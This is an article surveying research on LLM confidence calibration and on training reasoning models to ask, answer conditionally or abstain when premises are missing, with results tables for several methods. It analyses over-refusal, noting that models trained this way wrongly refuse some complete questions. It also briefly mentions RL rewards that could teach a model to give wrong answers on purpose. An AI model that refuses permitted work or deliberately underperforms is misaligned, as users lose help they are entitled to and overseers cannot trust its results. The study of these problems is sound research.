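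The proof uses the error εₛ = c(xₛ) − p*(xₛ). The mean squared error is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs, and here each difference εₜ − εₛ equals δₛₜ.

A model can meet both requirements and still give inaccurate confidences. Suppose an easy problem has success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, a hard one has 0.2 and 0.4, and the model gives confidences of 0.4 and 0.6 for each. Confidence rises by 0.2 on each problem, as it should, and the average success rate at each confidence level equals that confidence. Yet every confidence is off by 0.2, because the model can't tell the easy problem from the hard one. Squared error would reveal this, so it is the stricter test.

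In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an earlier standard, under which confidence should match accuracy at each stage and rise as information accumulates. They gave four open models hints one at a time, in guessing games and quiz questions. For their own readout, P(Sufficient), they asked the model whether the hints so far established its answer as the only correct one, and took the probability of a yes as its confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B in a city-guessing game, P(Sufficient) rose much more consistently than any other readout, scoring 0.69 against at most 0.38 on a scale where 1 means that confidence always rises and 0 means no trend. It was still badly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.35 between confidence and accuracy.

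Zhang and colleagues also replaced some hints with empty exchanges, such as asking whether the hint was valid and replying yes. P(Sufficient) separated real hints from this filler better than the other readouts. Steadily rising confidence suits a game in which every hint narrows the possible answers. For other questions, the chance of success may stay near zero after several relevant facts, until a decisive one arrives. Confidence that rises with each fact is then too high before the decisive one.

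### How SuffiCE works

SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation) starts with many evidence states for each problem. Li and colleagues drew problems from three sources, including MIMIC and MedQA. The MIMIC problems are 200 real emergency admissions, for which the model chooses among appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. The MedQA problems are 209 cases based on US medical licensing questions, for which the model names the diagnosis in its own words. In both sets, every state includes the patient's history, and different states add different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests.

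The third source was MuSiQue, with 280 questions that each need three paragraphs to answer. One question asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, another names Ali as the first convert, and the last says that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. The states range from the question alone to the question with all three paragraphs. Every state except the question alone contains exactly three paragraphs, with related but unhelpful ones replacing any that are missing, so the amount of text does not distinguish these states.

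The answering model then answers each state ten times, and a grader marks the answers. The share of correct answers, p̂(x), estimates the success probability. If three of the ten are correct, p̂(x) is 0.3.

To read the confidence, a prompt shows a copy of the model the same evidence and asks whether it is enough for a correct answer. The model must choose A, to answer now, or S, to seek more information. SuffiCE takes the probabilities of these two tokens without letting the model write anything:

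c(x) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(S))

This resembles the probability of "True" as a readout, except that there is no answer to judge yet. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights in the copy so that c(x) moves towards p̂(x). The loss is soft-label cross-entropy, the logarithmic score with a fraction in place of a right-or-wrong outcome:

loss = −p̂ · ln c − (1 − p̂) · ln(1 − c)

The loss is linear in p̂, so sampling errors cancel out on average and the expected loss is lowest at c = p*. Any other confidence raises the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

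p* · ln(p* / c) + (1 − p*) · ln((1 − p*) / (1 − c))

This excess is always at least 2(c − p*)², so the squared error, and therefore each of its two parts, is at most half the excess loss. For example, if p* is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the excess loss is 0.368, and half of that is 0.184, which is above the squared error of 0.16.

The answering model does not change during this training, so it cannot learn to give wrong answers on purpose, as some reinforcement-learning rewards encourage.

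Li and colleagues describe SuffiCE as the first method, to their knowledge, to train a model's confidence before it answers while varying the evidence. Other methods had already trained models to predict their own success before answering, some using success rates as the target. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained reasoning models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first estimate was the share of correct answers over repeated attempts, because the model had not yet produced a particular answer. The target for the second was whether the model's answer was correct. Using these separate targets reduced calibration error on every benchmark that differed from the training data. However, *CALIBER* did not vary the evidence for a question, so its training could not directly teach a model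 how confidence should change when a fact is missing.

### Results on three datasets

Li and colleagues tested four models on 60 to 80 held-out problems per dataset. They computed the Brier score against the success rate over ten answers instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome. Each cell below lists the scores for the untrained A-or-S readout, the same readout after Platt scaling, and SuffiCE, in that order. Lower scores are better.

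| Model | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 / 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.223 / 0.150 / 0.141 | 0.184 / 0.142 / 0.134 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 / 0.099 / 0.080 | 0.143 / 0.126 / 0.091 | 0.182 / 0.123 / 0.092 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 / 0.110 / 0.098 | 0.268 / 0.134 / 0.107 | 0.197 / 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 / 0.097 / 0.085 | 0.132 / 0.108 / 0.103 | 0.122 / 0.097 / 0.086 |

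SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained readout, but by only 5–28% compared with Platt scaling. The largest cut, 60%, was for Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA, where Platt scaling alone cut the score by 50%. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting the general level of confidence, which Platt scaling does by fitting two numbers. The correction has to be specific to the model and dataset. With the same prompt, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three.

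SuffiCE improved ranking, which Platt scaling cannot do. It raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.01 (Qwen3.5-4B on MedQA) and 0.16 (Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC). Better ranking matters for a system that answers only when it is confident. In one comparison, for a model the paper does not name, accuracy on the 10% of MuSiQue states with the highest confidence was 68.9% with SuffiCE and 55.2% with the untrained readout.

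Li and colleagues also measured how closely changes in confidence follow changes in success when the same problem gains evidence. On MuSiQue, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.72 with SuffiCE and 0.39 to 0.43 with Platt scaling. Support for SuffiCE is weaker on MedQA, where the gains for Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-4B were smaller than the variation between training runs.

A high correlation does not mean that confidence changes by the right amount. With SuffiCE, the change in confidence differed from the change in success by 0.18 to 0.29 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Platt scaling did nearly as well on the two clinical datasets, where its average error was at most 0.03 higher than SuffiCE's, but on MuSiQue its error was 0.05 to 0.10 higher.

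Ten samples per state are enough to compare the methods. Even exactly correct success probabilities would have a Brier score above zero, because ten answers give only a rough success rate. Li and colleagues put that minimum at 0.003 to 0.008, far below SuffiCE's average scores of 0.092 on MIMIC, 0.111 on MedQA and 0.097 on MuSiQue. Without the sampling noise, SuffiCE's scores correspond to a typical error of about 30 percentage points, measured as root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

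Some of that error is probably unavoidable. In the earlier example of four possible diagnoses, a model that always gives the most likely diagnosis has a success probability of 1 for 40% of such patients and 0 for the rest. The visible evidence doesn't distinguish the two groups, so even the right confidence, 40%, leaves an average squared error of 0.24. The minimum Li and colleagues calculated accounts only for randomness in the sampled answers, so the lowest score any estimator could reach from the evidence may be well above it.

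### Which evidence raises confidence

The arbitrator question belongs to a group in which each paragraph supplies the name needed to understand the next. Given only the first two of the three paragraphs, the answering model got just 6% of these questions right. The untrained readout's average confidence had risen with each helpful paragraph and was 0.71 at that point, while SuffiCE's was 0.16. When the last paragraph was added, SuffiCE's confidence and the success rate both rose. The paper does not name the model behind these averages either.

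Li and colleagues conclude that SuffiCE judges whether the chain of reasoning is complete. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the estimator may have learned to check for a passage with a suitable answer in it. The model often succeeded with only the last paragraph, which contains the answer, and one of the others. SuffiCE's confidence was high in those states too, although the chain had a gap. This check would work well on MuSiQue but might fail on questions whose answer appears in no single passage.

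SuffiCE does more than detect whether the evidence is complete. One MuSiQue question asks when the party that Alaska usually supports took control of the body that sets the rules of the US House and Senate. With all three needed paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B was right in only two of ten attempts, perhaps because the question is so awkwardly worded. The context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, but a confidence near 100% would have been far too high. SuffiCE's confidence was 19%, close to the model's 20% accuracy.

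A MedQA case about a two-day-old boy shows both a success and a weakness. He is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Qwen3.5-9B gave these results:

| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
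| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A system that needed 80% confidence to answer would wait for the biopsy if it used SuffiCE, but would answer from the history alone if it used the untrained readout. However, the biopsy report in the prompt describes the finding as consistent with Hirschsprung's disease. That is easy to recognise as decisive, so the case offers little evidence that SuffiCE can weigh subtler findings.

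With only the history, SuffiCE's confidence was 0.50 and the success rate was 0.20. Adding the examination or the X-ray doubled the success rate but barely changed confidence. That increase was only from two correct answers in ten to four, which limits what one can conclude. If the true success probability with the history alone were 50%, two or fewer correct answers in ten would still occur about 5% of the time. SuffiCE was probably overconfident here, but by an uncertain amount.

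### Training on complete evidence only

To test whether training needs varied evidence, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on only the complete version of each problem, for the same number of steps as SuffiCE. They still evaluated it on every evidence state.

| Dataset | Brier, complete only | Brier, SuffiCE | Change correlation, complete only | Change correlation, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
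| MIMIC | 0.130 | 0.098 | 0.251 | 0.393 |
| MedQA | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.554 | 0.630 |
| MuSiQue | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.532 | 0.666 |

Training on complete evidence gave about the same Brier scores as Platt scaling on MedQA and MuSiQue, and a worse score on MIMIC. But on MuSiQue it raised the change correlation from 0.356 for the untrained readout to 0.532, a gain more than half as large as SuffiCE's. Learning which complete problems are hard apparently also teaches a model something about missing evidence.

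The benefit may also come from the number of distinct training examples. Each problem has between four and eight states, so SuffiCE was trained on several times as many distinct examples as the other estimator, which repeated its smaller set more often. Training an estimator on complete evidence from several times as many problems would show how much of the benefit comes from varying the evidence.

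### New domains and other answering models

An estimator from one clinical dataset keeps part of its value on the other. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test dataset | Measure | Untrained | SuffiCE from the other dataset | SuffiCE from this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Brier | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| MedQA | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC | Brier | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
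| MIMIC | AUROC | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 |

Transfer improved ranking in both directions, but overall confidence stayed close to the success rate on the training dataset. Qwen3.5-9B is right 81% of the time on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA, so the estimator trained on MIMIC was overconfident on MedQA, and the one trained on MedQA was underconfident on MIMIC. The MedQA estimator's Brier score on MIMIC was worse than the untrained readout's. Platt scaling with labels from the test domain did better than the transferred estimator on both datasets. Using those labels to rescale the transferred confidence might correct its overall level while keeping its better ranking, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

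The targets also depend on which model answers. On the MuSiQue test states, Qwen3.5-4B was right 25% of the time and Kimi K2.6 43%, so confidence calibrated to one would be wrong for the other. Replacing the answering model requires collecting new answers, 15,000 for the MuSiQue training states alone, and retraining the estimator.

But the estimator doesn't have to be the model that answers the questions. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without seeing its answers. By Brier score, the 27-billion-parameter estimator matched or beat Kimi K2.6's own trained estimate on all three datasets, while the 4-billion-parameter estimator did much worse. SuffiCE therefore seems to depend more on judging a question's difficulty from its evidence than on any private access a model has to its own knowledge. A company could train an open model to estimate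 the reliability of a commercial one whose token probabilities it can't see.

### Live searches and reasoning

All of SuffiCE's evidence states were prepared in advance, whereas a live search can return material unlike anything in training. *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) tested a search controller that estimates the same quantity as SuffiCE, the chance that a fixed model will answer correctly from the evidence it has. The controller uses a logistic regression on seven measurements, including how strongly the passages support an answer and how much information is missing. With gpt-oss-120b on three sets of multi-step questions, it reached 68.5% accuracy with an average of 1.48 searches. Shuffling the estimates among comparable states lowered accuracy to 65.0% and raised the average to 1.81 searches, so the estimates were useful.

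Pu's estimator was much less useful with a different source of evidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.775 on Wikipedia passages to 0.651 on web snippets, and rescaling the scores would not reverse that loss. SuffiCE is much more complex and might cope better with unfamiliar sources, but Li and colleagues' transfer test changed only the clinical dataset, so it did not test this.

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate is not enough to decide whether to keep searching. SuffiCE's confidence is low both for the Alaska question with all its paragraphs and for the arbitrator type of question without its last paragraph. Another search could make the arbitrator type answerable, but the Alaska question already has every paragraph it needs. The letter S stands for seeking more information, but its probability in training depends only on how often the current evidence leads to a wrong answer.

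Chhikara's experiment shows what can happen when a system uses its confidence in an answer to decide whether to search again. The system answered if its confidence was at least 70% and otherwise requested more passages, up to three times. For Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, correcting the confidence raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 15.9% to 45.5%. But it answered only 7.3% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 15.9% to 3.3%, while the average number of searches rose from 0.26 to 2.92. Pu's controller separately estimates the chance that one more search will make the question answerable, and by default it searches again only if that chance is at least 10%.

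Li and colleagues also switched off reasoning in all four models. Reasoning can change how often a model succeeds with the same evidence, so the targets for a model that reasons would have to come from answers it gives after reasoning. Reasoning also gives the model new grounds for judging its answer. Finlay and colleagues' approach suggests using an estimate like SuffiCE's to decide whether to attempt an answer, and a separate estimate to judge the answer after the model has reasoned.

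## Teaching reasoning models to ask or abstain

Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE with reasoning switched off. Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that models that do reason in writing often express doubt and then give a definite answer anyway.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separate noticing from abstaining. They use three measures, all on questions that lack a needed fact. The detection rate is the share of responses in which the model recognises, somewhere in its reasoning, that information is missing. The overall abstention rate is the share in which it finally declines to answer. Abstention given detection is

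(responses that detect the gap and abstain) / (responses that detect the gap)

A language model did the labelling, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 96% of the time. In a check of 200 abstentions, every one mentioned the gap, so Gu and colleagues divide the abstention rate by the detection rate.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that information was missing in 45.3% of responses and abstained in 18.6%, which is 41.1% of the cases it detected. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%, or 40.0% of detected cases. Both models still answered in about 60% of the cases where they had detected the gap.

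Failing to detect the gap was still the more common problem. DeepSeek missed it in 54.7% of responses, and detected it but answered anyway in 26.7%. For Qwen, these shares were 47.1% and 31.8%. Even if both models had abstained every time they detected the gap, they would have done so on only about half of the questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found similar behaviour in five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 284 unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was lacking. Abstention ranged from 16.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. Many of the failures were unfinished responses. R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented an answer to 27.8% of the problems, but on another 55.3% it hit its length limit without reaching a conclusion, often after returning repeatedly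 to the same missing information.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the problem by interrupting their reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that never finished, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted. The models could usually also explain why the question was unanswerable, but this is weaker evidence because the request for an explanation revealed that the question was unanswerable. A third test used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. By the end of the reasoning, the probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy for most of the models.

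A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues also found that the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability at the interruptions when they failed to abstain than when they succeeded. "Err knowingly" may therefore be too strong. In many of these failures, the models were probably somewhat uncertain, but less so than when they abstained.

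The probe can also trigger a correction without retraining the model. When it signalled a gap, Liu and colleagues inserted an instruction not to assume unstated facts and prompted the model to finish early. Abstention rose to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 78.2% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1.1 and 1.5 points. These test problems came from the same collection as the probe's training problems. On another collection, abstention rose by 24 and 10 points.

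### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for both an error and "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never scores lower, however small p is.

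A penalty for errors changes this. Arize, an AI software company, quotes Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, on a rule with a confidence threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 60% it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and at 75% it scores 0, the same as abstaining.

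Vempala uses the term "behavioral calibration" for the goal that a model should abstain whenever its confidence is below the threshold for the situation. This rule only works well if the confidence is accurate. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is 90% confident will answer, because that confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question. If it is right only 60% of the time, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

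Kalai and colleagues want widely used benchmarks to adopt such scoring, because a separate hallucination test would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. In a talk on the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They trained three models by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems, then tested them on problems with a missing premise. Scores for how usefully the models handled the gap, out of 100, fell from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for Qwen3-14B, but rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.3 to 6.2.

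### Three useful replies to an incomplete problem

An error penalty makes abstaining worthwhile, but it gives no credit for a more helpful reply. Tong and colleagues use this example. In a contest with ten problems, each correct answer adds points and each wrong one subtracts points. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29. How many did she get right? The original problem said that a correct answer earns 5 points and an error costs 2, which makes the answer 7. Without those values, a model can still reply usefully in three ways:

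- **Ask:** "How many points does a correct answer add, and how many does a wrong one subtract?"
- **Give a conditional answer:** "If a correct answer adds g points and a wrong one subtracts l, she got (29 + 10l) / (g + l) right."
- **Abstain:** "I can't tell, because the problem doesn't give the point values."

Asking works best in a conversation where the user can supply the values. Giving the formula is better when the user may not reply, since they can fill in the values themselves. Abstaining is the fallback when neither would help.

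Tong and colleagues count two other replies as failures. One is to state an assumption, such as 5 and 2 points, and give a definite answer. The other is to answer 7 without mentioning any assumption.

However, 7 is a better guess than it looks. If the point values are whole numbers, a correct answer earns at most ten points, and an error loses no more than a correct answer earns, then a score of 29 is possible only with 5 points for a correct answer and a 2-point penalty for an error. A model that worked this out could justifiably have high confidence in 7, although the problem also allows stranger values, such as 4 and 7, which would make the answer 9. Reporting that confidence along with the assumptions would be better calibrated than refusing to answer, but would receive a lower score.

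### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing, and gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself, and the model is asked how many slices remain. It should note that the total number of slices is missing, declare the question unanswerable and stop reasoning at once.

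Training has two stages. First, the model learns the format from 1,091 examples written by another language model. Then comes reinforcement learning on a mainly mathematical collection of complete and incomplete problems. The model produces eight responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward adds these parts:

- **Format:** 1 point for following the required structure.
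- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final reply matches the verdict.
- **Task:** 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question or solving a complete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete one, and 0 for a wrong answer to either kind.
- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, only for failed responses. This favours shorter reasoning on incomplete questions and longer reasoning on complete ones.

Gu and colleagues compared the method with plain reinforcement learning, which used only the task reward, and with a prompt that told the untrained model to check for missing information first. They tested on held-out problems of the same type as the training problems and on history, mathematics, science and medical questions from AbstentionBench.

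| Model and method | Detected gap | Abstained | Abstained given detection | Complete questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek, plain RL | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% |
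| Qwen, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, plain RL | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

(The text of the paper gives 77.8% as Qwen's detection rate after plain reinforcement learning, which conflicts with the 69.4% in its results table.)

The models almost always abstained after detecting that a question was unanswerable, largely because the format requires them to stop at that point. Detection is therefore the more informative measure. It almost doubled for DeepSeek, but for Qwen it was no higher than with the prompt. Qwen's abstention rate rose by under seven points over the prompt, but it also refused more of the complete questions.

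Accuracy on complete questions also fell, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. The real loss may be larger because, according to an appendix, abstentions were removed before answers were scored for correctness. One intermediate version of Qwen answered 76.8% of the complete questions but has a listed accuracy of 89.0%, which is possible only if accuracy excludes abstentions. If the other accuracy figures also exclude them, correct answers fell to about 80% of all complete questions for DeepSeek and about 88% for Qwen.

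That intermediate version, trained only on the written examples, refused almost a quarter of the complete questions. Reinforcement learning eliminated most of these refusals. Judge-Then-Solve also cut the average response to an incomplete question from over 2,600 tokens to about 350. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Rewarding more than a refusal

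Judge-Then-Solve gives no extra credit for saying what is missing, whereas ACA-RL (Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning), developed by Tong and colleagues, rewards more useful replies. To make the training data, a language model maps the steps from a complete problem's conditions to its answer, picks a condition the solution needs, and removes or alters it. The model then rewrites the problem to read naturally. An automatic filter discards versions that remain answerable, leaving 120,000 incomplete problems.

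During training, about 30% of the problems are incomplete. A judge model sorts each reply to an incomplete problem into one of five classes, which determines its reward. The researchers' test, the Missing-Premise Benchmark, has 274 problems checked by people and uses the same classes with scores from 0 to 100:

| Reply to an incomplete problem | Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 | 100 |
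| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invents the premise silently | −1.0 | 0 |

ACA-RL was compared with training on answers alone and with training that rewards only "I don't know" on incomplete problems. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was used to measure any loss of performance on complete questions.

| Model | Training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K |
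|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answers only | 5.3 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | ACA-RL | 57.2 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 6.2 | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I don't know" | 51.3 | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ACA-RL | 53.6 | 81.4% |

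A model that refused every question would score 50 on the benchmark, so ACA-RL's lead over blanket refusal is only 2 to 7 points. The average score also doesn't show the mix of replies, since a model that asked for the missing premise half the time and invented it the other half would also score 50. During training, abstention appeared first, and questions and conditional answers gradually replaced some of it. The benchmark and the training rank replies the same way, so a different view of which replies are useful could change the result.

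In shorter runs with Qwen3-8B, raising the share of incomplete problems in training from 10% to 50% increased the benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for correctly explaining what information is missing. In one problem, the model must find x² + y, given that x is positive and cos(arctan x) = x, but y is never defined. The model earns 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small checking model judges that the response identifies the missing information. As in Judge-Then-Solve, the model loses a point for refusing a complete question. The reward is narrower than ACA-RL's because the correct conditional answer, about 0.618 + y, earns no points for abstention or explanation.

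Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first on 4,600 worked examples drawn from AbstentionBench, then by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. They report large gains over the starting model on three test sets, as well as strong performance on answerable questions. They also report that the trained model's abstention and explanations are competitive with those of far larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1. One of the test sets draws mostly on the same parts of AbstentionBench as the worked examples, so it is a weak test of how well the behaviour carries over to new kinds of questions.

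### Rewarding reasoning that stops at the gap

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models typically recognised missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions. Their reward, SURE, penalises whatever comes after that point. If the reasoning has n sentences and the model first mentions the gap in sentence k,

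reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · correct − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer to a complete question or an abstention on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notes the gap in sentence 5 and abstains after 20 sentences. It earns 1 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in practice the models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

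Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mix of 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. The models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's main text, or 14.7% according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and reasoning became 44% shorter. A simple penalty on total length shortened reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

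Rewarding only correct outcomes also improved abstention, with a 2-point loss, so the clearest benefit of the efficiency term is shorter reasoning. The prompt in these tests warned the models that information might be missing. Ordinary users rarely give such a warning, and the gains could differ without it.

### What a correct refusal shows about confidence

Under the threshold rule with t = 0.75, a model with 10% confidence and a model with 70% confidence both abstain. If the true chance of success is 10%, both decisions are correct, but the second model is overconfident by 60 percentage points.

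Testing many thresholds would reveal much more. Suppose a grader draws t at random between 0 and 1, tells the model, and multiplies every score by 1 − t, which doesn't change when answering pays. A correct answer then earns 1 − t and an error costs t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, its average score is

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = yq − q²/2 = ½ · [y − (q − y)²]

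A model can be scored on when it chooses to answer by setting a confidence threshold t, above which it answers and below which it abstains. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining earns 0. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this score is half of Damani and colleagues' reward, which is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. Calibrated confidence is therefore necessary for good decisions at every threshold, though not at any single one.

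None of the training methods here uses the threshold rule. In Judge-Then-Solve and Abstain-R1, a wrong answer to a complete question scores 0 and an abstention scores −1. SURE treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally wrong. Under these rewards, a model that has all the premises but doesn't know the answer should still guess. The methods therefore teach a model to abstain when the question is missing a fact, but not when the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

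Judge-Then-Solve's task reward does imply a threshold for missing premises. Let m be the probability that a premise is missing, and a the chance of solving the question if it is complete. Abstaining earns m − (1 − m) on average and answering earns (1 − m) · a, so abstaining pays when

m > (1 + a) / (2 + a)

The threshold is 67% for a question the model would certainly solve if nothing were missing. The model's estimate of m also depends on how often premises were missing in training. A model trained on data in which 30% or 60% of the questions were incomplete may greatly overestimate how often premises are missing in ordinary use.

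When most questions are complete, mistaken refusals can outnumber correct ones even if their rate is low. If 50 of 1,000 questions lacked a premise, DeepSeek with Judge-Then-Solve would correctly abstain on about 44 of them, at the rates in Gu and colleagues' tests. It would also refuse about 72 of the 950 complete questions, so more than 60% of its refusals would be mistakes.

None of the measurements in these studies can replace a calibration test. Tong and colleagues say that their score measures behaviour, not calibrated probability. Gu and colleagues report that Judge-Then-Solve raised the average uncertainty over the next token on incomplete questions from 0.36 to 0.63 nats, a unit of entropy, and interpret this as greater awareness of uncertainty. But an explanation of what is missing can be worded in many ways, while the steps of a calculation are often predictable, so the rise may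 partly reflect the kind of text the model writes. A direct test would ask the model for the probability that a premise is missing, or that its answer is right, and compare those probabilities with how often premises are missing or answers are right.

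## Distracting passages and the confidence they add

Even when a question contains every fact it needs, the model can receive distracting text along with it. Retrieval systems often return such text because they look for passages that resemble the question, and a close match may not answer it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how unhelpful passages affect models' stated confidence, then trained models to discount such passages.

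### Four kinds of passage

One of their test questions concerns a segment of *The Simpsons* in which Maggie's real father turns out to be an alien called Kang. The model has to say which planet he comes from, and the right answer is Rigel VII. A retrieved passage can be one of four kinds:

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Support for the right answer | An encyclopedia entry that says Kang comes from Rigel VII |
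| Related | The same subject, but not enough to answer | Background on the show's Halloween episodes |
| Irrelevant | Nothing connected to the question | Instructions for making sourdough bread |
| Counterfactual | Support for a wrong answer | An account in which Kang comes from Omicron Persei 8 |

Sorting passages this way requires the right answer. A model without that answer has two passages that each name a planet, and the text may not show which is gold and which is counterfactual.

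### Adding noise to a good passage

For questions from four collections, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages of the three unhelpful kinds, which they call noise. They gave a model the gold passage either alone or with two noise passages of one kind. The model reasoned step by step, then stated its answer and its confidence. The table averages the results over the four collections and over the gold passage's place in the prompt (first, second or third):

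| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B ECE | Llama-3.1-8B AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

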